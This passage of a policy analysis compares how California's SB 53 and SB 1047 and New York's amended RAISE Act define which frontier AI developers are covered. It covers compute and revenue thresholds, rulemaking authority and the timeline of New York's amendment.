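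SB 53's revenue test adds duties for large developers, whereas SB 1047's cost floor helped determine which models were covered at all. Under SB 53, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has basic duties whatever its revenue, such as publishing a short transparency report and reporting serious incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it must also publish and follow a detailed safety framework.

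Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations when an H100-hour costs $1. At that price the compute costs $83 million, so SB 1047 would have exempted the model, but SB 53 subjects the company to its full set of duties. A startup with $200 million in revenue that trains the same model has only the basic duties under SB 53. Neither company's duties under SB 53 change if the price of compute doubles or halves.

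SB 53 is also more rigid than SB 1047, because no agency can change its 10^26 figure. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how the Legislature should update the definitions. It may suggest criteria based on capabilities, which SB 1047 did not allow its agency to adopt. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* called the loss of rulemaking power "a notable change".

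The change also fits poorly with the advice California received after the veto. The report by Bommasani and colleagues urged policymakers to create ways to update thresholds and replace the metrics altogether. Newsom had written in his veto message that "adaptability is critical". SB 53 provides for regular advice on both the thresholds and the metrics, but any update still has to go through the Legislature and the governor.

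### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act is another law on the safety of the largest AI models. According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed used the cost of compute to define which developers it covered, but she had already agreed with legislative leaders to replace that test with a $500 million revenue requirement.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original act would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment brought the act closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the new revenue threshold is identical to California's and that the alignment could help large developers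 comply in several states. Hochul's agreement with legislators is therefore only weak evidence that a cost test had proved unworkable, especially since the original act had never taken effect.

The amended act gives the New York Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. That authority does not necessarily let the department change a threshold written into the statute. California gave no agency comparable authority over the scope of SB 53.

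New York's RAISE Act also shows how long legislative changes can take. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the Legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December, and she approved the amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about a year and a half after legislators first passed it.
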